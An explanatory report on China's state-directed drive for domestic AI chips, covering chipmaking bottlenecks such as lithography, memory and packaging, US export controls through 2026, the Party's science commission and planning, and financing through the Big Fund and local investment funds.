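# China's state-led push for its own AI chips: how it is organised and how outsiders judge its progress

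## What does it take to make an AI chip, and where is China cut off?

China is trying to design and manufacture its own AI chips, the processors that train and run artificial intelligence, without foreign suppliers. The state-led effort also covers the memory attached to the chips and the machines that make both. The Communist Party sets the priorities, state funds supply part of the money, and companies do the work, including Huawei, which designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and SMIC, the country's leading foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others). Chinese leaders wanted a self-sufficient chip industry long before the AI boom, but the effort became far more urgent in October 2022, when the United States began to require licences for selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.

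Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimated in 2026 that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI computing power that year as the American chip designer Nvidia. Most of China's gap with the leaders comes from a few manufacturing steps where one or two foreign companies supply the best equipment or parts, and governments have restricted what those companies may sell to China. Analysts disagree about how quickly China can catch up, partly because Chinese companies disclose little about their factories.

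### Design and printing

Engineers lay out a chip's billions of transistors (microscopic switches) with design software. Siemens EDA and the American companies Synopsys and Cadence dominate that market, and Empyrean is the best-known Chinese substitute. The finished design goes to a foundry. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips, and SMIC is its Chinese counterpart.

The foundry starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 mm across. Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan are the leading wafer makers, and National Silicon Industry Group is a Chinese alternative. The foundry builds the circuit on the wafer in dozens of layers. For each layer, it deposits a thin film, coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, and uses light to print a pattern on the coating, a step called lithography. Etching machines then carve the pattern into the film. The Dutch company ASML leads in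 lithography machines, and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment is the main Chinese maker. Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan lead in etching machines, competing with the Chinese firms AMEC and Naura. Once the layers are complete, the foundry or a packaging company cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. A die that does the chip's calculations is called a logic die.

Lithography limits how densely a foundry can pack transistors, because the finest lines that one exposure can print depend on the wavelength of the light: the longer the wavelength, the coarser the lines. Inside the machine, light passes through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer, and a lens shrinks the image onto the wafer. A short formula gives the finest repeating lines that one exposure can print:

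half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The factor k₁ sums up the quality of the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

Immersion DUV, the most advanced lithography that Chinese chipmakers can use, uses deep-ultraviolet light of 193 nm. A layer of water between the lens and wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. The formula then gives a minimum of about 36 nm, and production machines reach about 38 nm, or one line every 76 nm. EUV machines, which only ASML sells commercially, use extreme-ultraviolet light of 13.5 nm. Even with a smaller aperture of 0.33, they can print a line about every 26 nm. The tightest wiring repeats about every 40 nm in a 7 nm-class chip and about every 30 nm in a 5 nm-class chip. EUV can print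 either in a single exposure, but immersion DUV cannot.

Chipmakers without EUV get round the limit by multipatterning, which means exposing one layer several times. In the simplest version, the foundry splits the pattern between two masks, each holding every other line. It prints and etches the first set, coats the wafer again, and prints and etches the second set in the gaps. Two passes at 76 nm give a line every 38 nm, which is just fine enough for the wiring of a 7 nm-class chip. In another version, the foundry prints temporary lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the lines, leaving two thin walls where each line stood. Doing this twice turns one line into four. Further exposures trim the walls into the shapes the circuit needs. A 5 nm-class chip needs the more elaborate methods on more of its layers.

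Multiple exposures make chips slower and more expensive to produce. A layer with four exposures occupies a lithography machine for roughly four times as long, so the machine produces fewer wafers. Each pass also adds deposition and etching steps, and must align with the previous one to within a few nanometres. Alignment errors ruin dies, so yield (the share of dies that work) tends to fall as passes are added. Epoch AI expects SMIC to be unable to print anything denser than a 5 nm equivalent until at least the end of the decade.

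Labels such as "7 nm" and "5 nm" name generations of chipmaking, or process nodes, and no longer measure any physical feature. A 7 nm-class chip, for example, has features spaced 40 nm apart. Transistor density is a better guide to how advanced a process is. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, which it calls N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin generation, fits 224 million. Epoch AI classes N+3 as a 7 nm node in one passage and as a 5–7 nm equivalent in another. A news report that a Chinese company has made a "5 nm chip" is therefore weak evidence of how advanced the chip is until somebody has measured its density.

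### Memory, packaging and the server

A logic die can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, and the gap has grown over time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years through 2025, while their memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double.

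AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, to move data quickly between memory and processor. To make it, manufacturers grind memory dies down to a few tens of micrometres, etch vertical holes through them, fill the holes with copper and stack the dies. The stack sits right beside the logic die, connected to it by thousands of short wires, far more than an ordinary memory chip on a circuit board has. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate HBM, while the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC only began to expand production in 2026.

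Two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 show how memory can limit a chip's speed. The 950PR and the 950DT share the same logic die, but the PR moves 1.6 terabytes a second to and from its memory and the DT moves 4. Epoch AI infers that the PR uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory that CXMT already makes in volume. Suppose a language model's weights (its learned numbers) fill 100 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of them for each fragment of a word it writes. The DT could read them at most 40 times a second and the PR 16, however fast the chips did the arithmetic. Huawei therefore intends the PR for processing users' prompts, which takes more calculation per byte moved, and keeps its scarce HBM for the DT.

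Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks into one finished chip. They usually sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring that carries signals between them. One bad joint can waste every good die in the package. Packaging matters more for AI chips than for most others because the size of a logic die is limited. A lithography machine exposes one rectangle of the wafer at a time, which limits a die to about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power per chip put several dies in a package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Huawei replaced the two dies of about 665 square millimetres in its 910C with two of about 400 in the 950, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect.

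TSMC leads in this kind of packaging too, but China is less dependent here than anywhere else in the chain. Its packaging companies, including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, have done contract work for the world's chipmakers for decades. Epoch AI's survey of the equipment for stacking dies found that export controls don't cover most of the tools for cutting and bonding them, which come from suppliers such as Besi of the Netherlands and EV Group of Austria. The controls do cover the tools that fill the vertical holes with metal and some of the tools that etch those holes.

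The last step is to turn chips into a server. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results and sit idle while they wait. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack so that each can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, but only 100 to chips outside the rack. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips at 400 gigabytes a second each. Software divides the work among the chips. Nvidia uses CUDA, and Huawei's substitute, CANN, is much less mature.

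### Counting unlike chips

To add up such different chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, based on the Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate on 8-bit numbers by the H100's rate of 1,979 trillion operations a second. The Ascend 910C has no native support for this type of 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares the two chips' rates on 16-bit numbers instead. An Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it counts as roughly half an H100.

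The measure is convenient, but it rests on a single number from a specification sheet and leaves out memory, among other things. The 950PR and 950DT each count as half an H100, although the DT has two and a half times the PR's memory bandwidth. The DT roughly matches the H100's bandwidth, so the measure understates its performance on work that depends mainly on memory.

The sum also leaves out networking, so a thousand chips in a fast network count the same as a thousand in separate boxes. It leaves out software too, which can affect performance more than a generation of hardware does. Epoch AI cites a test by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (word fragments) a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. For Huawei, Epoch AI thinks real performance falls below the H100-equivalent figure on balance, because CANN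 lags so far behind CUDA. Totals in H100-equivalents are best read as estimates of the hardware's maximum performance.

### The controls, 2019 to 2026

The oldest of the important restrictions rests on Dutch rather than American rules. ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export an EUV machine. SMIC ordered one in 2018, but the Dutch government, under pressure from Washington, did not renew the licence when it lapsed in 2019. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, and SMIC has relied on DUV for everything it has achieved at 7 nm and beyond.

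The American rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. The first large one, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), appeared on 7 October 2022. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) described two targets, advanced computing chips and the means of manufacturing them. The manufacturing controls were aimed at China's ability to replace the chips it could no longer buy. The rule also used what is called a foreign direct product rule, under which a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence if its maker used American technology, software or tools.

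Nvidia soon designed around the limits. The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic and the speed of links between chips, so the company sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links. A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of link speed. The main test became total processing performance, or TPP, which is the peak rate in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, and the licence requirement starts at 4,800. The 2023 rule also covered sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That provision still holds. BIS issued guidance on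 31 May 2026 to remove doubts about whether it applied to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A companion rule in October 2023 added more chipmaking tools to the list.

The next controls covered memory. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024 and controlled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the first time, with compliance required from 31 December. Chinese firms had bought heavily beforehand, and Epoch AI puts their stockpile at more than 10 million stacks. The rule also extended American jurisdiction to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment, but exempted a list of allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, that can impose their own controls. It clarified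 that the keys that unlock controlled design software need a licence whenever the software does. BIS justified the rule by citing China's decades-long pursuit of an "independent and controllable" chip industry, though each new control has also given Chinese buyers another reason to want such an industry.

In January 2026 the United States loosened its controls on finished chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 TPP and have a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory, is under both limits. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed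 half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders.

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the change in policy would shrink the performance gap created by the controls from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. These figures compare peak speeds on paper, and sales can still be refused after a case-by-case review. The presumption of denial still applies to better chips and to sales of the H200 to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country. The rule did not loosen the controls on HBM or chipmaking equipment, so it offered China foreign chips without making it easier to produce its own.

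The most recent rule covers remote access to chips outside China. Chinese companies had been renting time on Nvidia hardware in data centres abroad, and BIS (2026) announced on 15 November that it would align controls on remote access with those on physical shipments. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force from 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million TPP across a data centre or a group of linked ones, or about 760 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The requirement exempts the recommendation systems of online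 shops and social media companies.

The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion from those countries too high. Foundries and packaging companies abroad must assume that an advanced logic die belongs to a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and the rule gives designers from restricted countries fewer ways to overcome that assumption. Chinese companies that want advanced AI chips made to their own designs therefore depend increasingly on SMIC.

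## Who directs the effort?

Replacing foreign suppliers at so many steps of chipmaking takes more coordination than any one company can manage. In March 2023 the Communist Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission, which ranks above the government's ministries, to coordinate such work. The Party publicly names the technologies it wants but publishes very little about individual chip projects, so outsiders infer much of what they say about the chain of command from speeches, appointments and the few cases on record.

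### From Xi Jinping to the provinces

Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, is at the top. The political scientist Tai Ming Cheung explains in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (2025) that the Party gave the commission four jobs. It deliberates on national science strategy, strengthens the Party's leadership over scientific work, decides on strategic tasks and major research projects, and coordinates the national laboratories and joint work between the military and civilian sectors. Cheung thinks choosing the strategic tasks and projects is probably its main concern.

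For fifteen months the Party did not reveal who ran the commission. In June 2024 state media identified its head as Ding Xuexiang, according to Zheng, in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*. Ding trained as a materials scientist, spent ten years as Xi's chief of staff and joined the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making group, in 2022. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier meets foreign representatives attending International Science Council meeting* (2026) reports that he still held that seat and was still vice-premier on 21 October 2026, but it does not mention the commission.

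The only other member on public record is the natural-resources minister, whose ministry disclosed the appointment. A Beijing city report mentions three full meetings of the commission by the start of 2024. The commission has special groups, but their members and subjects are secret. Cheung infers that the commission reports to Xi, either directly or through the Standing Committee, which would leave the final decisions with him.

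Below the commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology acts as its secretariat and looks after national laboratories, basic research and major research projects. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees industry. The planning ministry, formally the National Development and Reform Commission, compares provincial plans with the national one. Another agency supervises the companies owned by the central government and about two dozen research consortia led by those companies.

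Provinces and cities have their own budgets and can offer a chip factory cheap land, tax relief and loans. More than ten provinces had set up their own science commissions by mid-2024, and the provincial Party secretary and governor co-chair many of them. At a government meeting on the chip industry on 4 August 2026, officials in Jiangsu, a coastal province next to Shanghai, promised more support for materials, core devices and manufacturing processes, with the province, cities and counties acting together, according to the financial news site Eastmoney (2026).

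The state funds its priorities through a series of plans. The Party's Central Committee issues proposals for a five-year plan, and the government expands them into a full text for the national legislature to pass. Ministries then write narrower plans and lists of major projects. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, an English translation of the plan for 2026–2030, says that projects must follow the plan, that funds are allocated according to the projects, and that central government money goes first to the plan's major tasks. For a research project, officials either choose a lead organisation or publish the technical problem and invite bids. The five-year plan also calls for trials of prizes and subsidies that the state pays only after a project succeeds.

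The plan's targets for industry carry less force than its binding targets, such as cuts in carbon emissions, for which the government makes particular regions and departments responsible. For industrial development, the government commits only to creating favourable conditions, so a province that fails to build a chip industry has not violated the plan.

### The 2023 reorganisation

Before 2023, several "leading small groups", committees of senior officials that coordinate the ministries, shared oversight of science policy. The premier chaired the most important one, which belonged to the State Council, China's cabinet. When the commission absorbed these groups, the power to design science policy passed from the government to the Party, according to Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023) in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*. They also explain that a small group mainly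 coordinates, whereas a commission makes policy and can issue authoritative documents in its own name.

The science ministry gained political standing as the commission's secretariat but lost money and administrative work. Its largest grant-managing agency, with a 2022 budget of about 13 billion yuan, moved to the National Natural Science Foundation, which the ministry oversees only indirectly. The industry ministry took over the 169 national high-technology zones, whose firms accounted for about 13% of China's GDP in 2020. Reformers wanted to stop the officials who set research strategy from also steering grants towards favoured projects. A 2018 reorganisation had tried to do the same and failed.

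In July 2023, before the commission had held a public event, Naughton and colleagues predicted that Xi would chair it with Ding as a deputy, and they tied its future dominance to Xi's personal leadership. Ding became chair instead. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society Policy Institute, whom Zheng quotes, took this as a sign that Xi felt politically secure enough to delegate. With Ding as chair, the commission's influence depends on his access to Xi, which outsiders cannot observe.

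Other predictions have held up better. As Naughton and colleagues expected, the science ministry runs the commission's daily business, and Cheung considers the minister, Yin Hejun, almost certain to be head of the commission's office. Naughton's group also thought the commission would handle civilian strategic technology and leave weapons to older bodies, and Cheung divided the responsibilities the same way two years later. The group expected high-end chips to be a harder case than quantum computing or space, because chipmaking depends more on global cooperation and markets. SMIC's continuing lack of EUV machines fits that forecast.

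### The new whole-nation system and its predecessors

The commission's main method is what Chinese leaders call the new whole-nation system. The original version dates from 1962, after China had broken with the Soviet Union and lost its main source of foreign technology. The Party set up a Central Special Commission under Premier Zhou Enlai to develop nuclear weapons and missiles. This body coordinated 26 ministries and 900 organisations, and could assign scarce scientists and factories to the task. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and launched a satellite in 1970.

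That method suited a few military goals for which cost hardly mattered. A bomb programme needs only a small number of working devices, but a chip programme has to produce many working dies at a price customers will pay, then do so again with a better process a few years later. The state can't raise a factory's yield by ordering it to make chips.

Officials began adapting the old method to a market economy with 16 "megaprojects" under a science plan for 2006–2020. One, known in the industry as Project 02, funded chipmaking equipment and complete manufacturing processes. Project 01 covered chips, electronic components and basic software. According to Glenn Tiffert of the Hoover Institution, in *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* (2023), a related plan for 2016–2020 set goals for Chinese-made etching machines for the 14 nm node and immersion DUV machines for 28 nm. Tiffert judged that by 2023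 China could equip a production line entirely with its own tools only at 90 nm. Its best etching and heat-treatment machines reached only 28 nm.

Those results were poor relative to the goals, but Tiffert also credits the state projects of 1990 to 2014 with laying the foundations of today's industry. SMIC was among the main beneficiaries. In 2014 the government issued a guideline that aimed for 16–14 nm production and created the Big Fund, a state investment vehicle. The megaprojects had paid for research and development, while the Big Fund let the state buy stakes in chip companies.

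A second round of 16 megaprojects runs to 2030. The public list includes artificial intelligence, quantum computing and new materials, but none of the project titles mentions chips or chipmaking equipment. The state may have moved chip research into other programmes or classified it. China has never published its science plan for 2021–2035, which might have settled the question.

Xi presided over the adoption of a formal resolution on the new whole-nation system in September 2022. The published excerpts describe organising work on "bottleneck" technologies so that the government directs research institutes and companies towards national needs while the market still plays the decisive part in allocating resources. An ordinary subsidy lowers costs for any company that qualifies, and the company decides what to make. Under the new system, the government specifies a product or technical result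 and makes one organisation responsible for it. That organisation leads a consortium that takes the work from laboratory research through to the customer. Naughton and colleagues add that the state changes each member's rewards, so that a research institute earns credit for meeting technical targets and less for publishing papers.

Researchers have reconstructed one such consortium from published documents. It develops devices from gallium nitride, a material for high-frequency radio chips. A centre belonging to the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group leads it, and the 21 participants are four national technology centres, four research institutes, two universities and eleven companies. Only two of the companies are private. There is no comparable public account of a consortium working on advanced AI chips, and the authorities generally treat such details as classified, so it is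 unclear whether the gallium nitride consortium is typical.

### What the 15th Five-Year Plan promises on chips

China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026 and the text came out the next day, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Integrated circuits come first in a list of six fields in which the leadership wants "decisive breakthroughs", ahead of machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The main goals for chips, set out in a box on new industries, are to refine mature process nodes, improve advanced manufacturing, speed up work on key equipment, materials and components, and develop high-performance processors and high-density memory. Another box, on frontier science, adds high-performance AI chips and the software to run them.

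These passages give no process node, production volume, yield or deadline, and they do not mention lithography by name. None of the plan's 20 headline indicators concerns chips either. The plan does set numerical targets in other areas, such as about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power in operation, at least 100 gigawatts of offshore wind, and 500,000 base stations for an upgraded form of 5G.

Earlier targets may explain the reticence. In 2015 the government's Made in China 2025 programme set targets for China to produce 40% of the chips it consumed by 2020 and 70% by 2025. IC Insights, a market research firm that Tiffert cites, estimated in January 2021 that the actual share for 2020 was 15.9%, or 5.9% counting only companies with headquarters in China. The targets then disappeared from official language.

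Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society Policy Institute, offers another explanation for the missing numbers in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments. He thinks Beijing has shifted its main focus from catching up on one manufacturing node to strengthening everything around computing, including software and data. Secrecy could also be the reason, and the public text doesn't show which explanation is right. Without the numbers, outsiders have no official measure of whether the chip effort is on schedule.

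The plan also commits the state to "extraordinary measures" in the six fields, which EUCLERA translates as "unconventional measures". The phrase first appeared in the Party's proposals of October 2025. The consultancy Trivium China, in *Beijing vows "extraordinary measures" for tech self-sufficiency* (2025), found its meaning unclear but expected a more aggressive push to replace foreign technology, and gave as an example a recent ban on imports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. On that reading, the measures include blocking foreign competitors so that Chinese companies have to buy from Chinese suppliers.

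The sentences around the phrase in the plan suggest a milder meaning, as they deal with assigning talent to major tasks, choosing research teams by open competition, running rival teams against each other, and assessing risks to economic security. Both readings could be right, since a ban on foreign chips creates customers for Chinese ones but does not solve the engineering problems. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, writing in the DigiChina forum, argues that the state can do little more to speed up research on advanced chips, so planners have turned to getting more out of the hardware China already has.

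The leadership kept pressing for progress after the plan passed. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Ding told members of China's two national academies to use the new system to mobilise resources nationwide for core technologies. On 21 October the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a joint opinion that again demanded decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, according to the business news outlet Yicai (2026). The opinion identified basic components, software, materials and manufacturing processes as weak links.

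### How centralised is it in practice?

Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau, in *Whole-of-Nation Innovation* (2024), doubts that Beijing concentrates resources as much as its slogans suggest. He found no public evidence of a shortlist of top priorities. Other researchers had counted about 50 priority technologies, which he considers too many and too broad to concentrate resources on. Data on research funding, investment, publications and patents showed no clear ranking either.

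The lack of a published shortlist is weak evidence on its own that none exists, because a government with a secret list would publish much the same documents as one without a list. Journalists' accounts of a secret project in Shenzhen to build an EUV machine suggest that some concentrated efforts are kept hidden. The funding and patent data are stronger evidence, although classified projects would leave fewer traces there too. Groenewegen-Lau wrote before the Party named its six fields, but those fields include all of "advanced materials", which still leaves most of the hard choices open.

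Rivalry between ministries is better documented. Naughton and colleagues found signs that officials were still disputing the transfer of the high-technology zones from the science ministry to the industry ministry months after it was announced. The science ministry was supposed to manage the whole path from research to product, but the industry ministry now controlled the zones and many of the intermediaries involved. Before the reform, some researchers had renamed the same project to collect funds from several ministries.

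Local governments have pursued chips on a larger scale than any central planner would have chosen. Tiffert counts more than 110 new factories announced between 2014 and 2021, with committed investment of $196 billion. Many provinces and cities preferred prestigious foreign manufacturers such as Intel, Samsung and TSMC to Chinese ones, because the foreign firms offered better technology and a safer return. Zhejiang province alone planned 50 research consortia for 2023 to 2027. Schaefer describes a similar rush to build data centres, often without regard to demand or the capacity of the local grid. The new plan gives central planners more say over where data centres go.

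Some of this duplication may be useful. When nobody knows which technical approach will work, several competing teams are more likely to succeed than one, and Naughton and colleagues warn that central officials could damage a productive market by trying to make it more orderly. Chinese officials have made similar points. Wang Zhigang, then science minister, said in early 2023 that the government was not the main force in solving key technological problems.

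Under the 15th plan, companies that lead national projects are to have more freedom to choose their technical approach and partners and to decide how funds are divided. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sees this as an admission that China still struggles to turn discoveries in state laboratories into products. Huawei had already started several consortia of its own with government backing, so some projects that look centrally ordered probably began as company proposals.

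Companies that don't lead national projects mostly respond to prices and contracts. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management points to government purchasing and cheaper electricity for data centres that use Chinese processors. He says Beijing makes the chips it prefers the cheapest option rather than telling companies which to adopt. He worries that nobody knows whether the chips these incentives favour are a good technical choice.

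## Who pays for it, and who buys the chips?

State-backed funds buy shares in Chinese chip companies, state banks lend to them, and Beijing and the provinces give them grants and tax breaks. The companies also raise growing sums on the stock market. Customers now pay for part of the effort too, because officials have pushed Chinese buyers away from Nvidia.

### The Big Fund

The Big Fund buys shares in chip companies, often new ones issued to raise money. A company never has to repay this money as it would a loan, but the fund becomes a part-owner, which it would not if it gave a grant. The fund gains or loses with the company's value and can sell its stake later.

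The fund consists of three companies with separate capital and shareholders. Ebrahimi describes the first two in *China's SME Industrial Policy in 5 Charts* (SME stands for semiconductor manufacturing equipment), and TechNode lists the owners of the third.

| Phase | Size of fund | Finance Ministry's stake | Main investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | 36.47% | Two-thirds to chip factories |
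| 2019 | 204.1 billion yuan | 11.02% | Factories, memory and more suppliers |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan | 17.44% | Equipment, materials, packaging and AI chips |

The third phase has 19 shareholders. The Finance Ministry's stake is about 60 billion yuan. The investment arm of China Development Bank, a state lender for policy projects, holds 10.47%, and Shanghai Guosheng Group, owned by the city government, holds 8.72%. China Construction Bank, Bank of China, ICBC and Agricultural Bank of China hold 6.25% each, and Bank of Communications holds 5.81%. Together, these five commercial banks have promised about 106 billion yuan, more than the ministry.

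The first phase invested in 23 companies, including SMIC, the packaging company JCET, the toolmaker Naura and the memory maker YMTC, according to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026). Little of its money went to equipment and materials, 6% according to Ebrahimi and about 1% each according to TrendForce's *China's "Big Fund III" Invested RMB 450 Million in Semiconductor Equipment* (2025). The second phase made its largest investment, $1.5 billion, in SMIC. It also holds about 8.7% of the memory maker CXMT, and the first two phases together own about 23% of YMTC.

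The Big Fund's third phase invests mostly through sub-funds. One of them, SDIC Jixin, has 71 billion yuan, 99.9% of it from the Big Fund, and invests mainly in equipment and materials. In September 2025 it committed up to 450 million yuan to Piotech Jianke, which develops machines for bonding and stacking chips. It has also taken a 25% stake in Nantong Crystal, which makes synthetic quartz for lithography, according to DQIndia's *China's Big Fund Phase III invests in lithographic material related company*.

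Huaxin Dingxin, another sub-fund, covers packaging and reusable chip designs. Notebookcheck reports that it has an initial allocation of 93 billion yuan, managed by Huaxin Investment Management. Its first disclosed purchases were small. It bought 31.58% of a design company for 300 million yuan and 18% of a packaging company in Hefei. A third group of investments has gone to AI-chip designers, including TsingMicro, and to YunSilicon, which makes chips that connect processors.

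In August 2026 TrendForce, citing the Chinese trade outlet ijiwei, described this as a move away from funding factories for older process nodes. But the Big Fund evidently still pays for factories. In October its sub-fund Huaxin Dingxin took 15% of a new factory company in Wuxi that belongs to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry. A Wuxi city fund took 20% and a China Development Bank vehicle took 14%, Eastmoney reported. The company's registered capital rose from $6.7 million to $4.17 billion, so Huaxin Dingxin's share comes to more than $600 million, far more than its earlier disclosed deals.

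The Big Fund's largest recent transaction brought SMIC no new cash. In June 2026 SMIC issued shares worth 40.6 billion yuan to five shareholders of its Beijing subsidiary, including the Big Fund, in exchange for the 49% of the subsidiary that SMIC did not already own. The fund swapped its stake in the unlisted subsidiary for shares it can sell on an exchange. *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026) reports that the deal was the largest ever on Shanghai's Star Market, an exchange for technology companies.

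### Why registered capital is not money spent

The fund's 344 billion yuan is registered capital, the amount shareholders have promised to put in. The state banks that announced their stakes in May 2024 expected to pay within ten years. The fund's managers then have to find companies to invest in, and each sub-fund goes through the same process.

A smaller fund shows how the payments work. SDIC Electronics (2026), a listed company in a central state investment group, announced on 3 December that it and four partners planned a 1 billion yuan chip fund in Wuxi. The partners will pay 60% first and the rest in two instalments of 20%. The fund will have four years to invest and six more to sell its stakes. The fund's future manager has received half of its registered capital of 100 million yuan.

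The Big Fund has also invested gradually. By March 2022, two and a half years after it began, the second phase had announced investments of 79 billion yuan, or 39% of its capital. The third phase disclosed its first project, Piotech Jianke, in September 2025, 16 months after registration. That project took about 0.1% of the phase's capital.

Registered capital can understate spending as well as overstate it. Companies can book most of what investors pay for shares as a reserve that doesn't count towards registered capital. By May 2025 investors had put 2.17 billion yuan into Shenyang Zhengxin, a company formed to buy Compart, a Singapore-based maker of parts that control gas flow in chipmaking machines. Shenyang Zhengxin's registered capital was only 100,000 yuan until July 2026, when it rose to about 11.3 million and SDIC Jixin became a shareholder, the news site ifeng (2026) reported. The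 buyers also borrowed 1 billion yuan from a bank.

In 2025 the government set up a National Artificial Intelligence Fund of 60.06 billion yuan, of which 60 billion came from the third phase of the Big Fund, the state chip fund (Zhang Xinyue, 2025). Adding the two funds together counts that 60 billion twice. The AI fund also invests in algorithms, data and applications, so some of the Big Fund's money may never reach a chip company.

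### Local funds, banks, tax breaks and the stock market

Provinces and cities also run their own funds. China's government guidance funds try to attract other investors alongside public money. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts their committed capital at 7.7 trillion yuan across all industries over two decades. Shenzhen launched a 5 billion yuan chip fund in October 2025, according to the German research institute MERICS, and a Shanghai chip fund grew more than elevenfold to 6 billion yuan, according to China Economic Review's *Semiconductors and self-sufficiency*.

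The city of Shanghai also invests through a fund that buys into other funds. In January 2026 four of its chip sub-funds planned to invest 1.4 billion yuan. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) describes a fivefold amplification effect. Where the additional investors are also state funds, adding up announcements would again count the same money more than once.

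State-owned companies and research bodies also invest. In July 2026 the insurer China Life announced a 5 billion yuan partnership to invest in chip companies. A month earlier CXMT had formed a 3.91 billion yuan fund with a Guangdong trust company, a Shanghai state fund, Alibaba and the toolmaker AMEC, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (2026). The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which answers to the cabinet, helped start two AI-chip designers, Hygon and Cambricon. Dohmen's (2025) *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* traces early money for Hygon to the academy's holding company, and the launch of Cambricon to the investment arm of one of its institutes.

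State-owned investors do not seem to follow the Big Fund closely. Ebrahimi measured what proportion of toolmakers' investment came from state-owned companies in the three months after the Big Fund bought the toolmakers' shares. That proportion fell by 25% in one year, rose by 8% in the next and fell by 11% in 2023. For AMEC, state-owned investors all moved in the same direction in only four of eleven such periods. The sample is small and three months is a short time, but the result fits the loose coordination that researchers have found in other parts of the chip effort.

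Tax breaks follow set rules more closely than grants, which local officials can raise or cut from year to year. A company that qualifies as a high-tech enterprise pays corporate income tax at 15% instead of 25%, and research spending qualifies for further deductions. Tax relief is worth little to a company without profits, so it favours established chipmakers over young toolmakers. Ebrahimi estimates that Chinese toolmakers received $0.50 billion in grants and tax credits in 2023 and $1.78 billion from state purchases of their shares. Grants recovered that year, while tax credits continued to fall.

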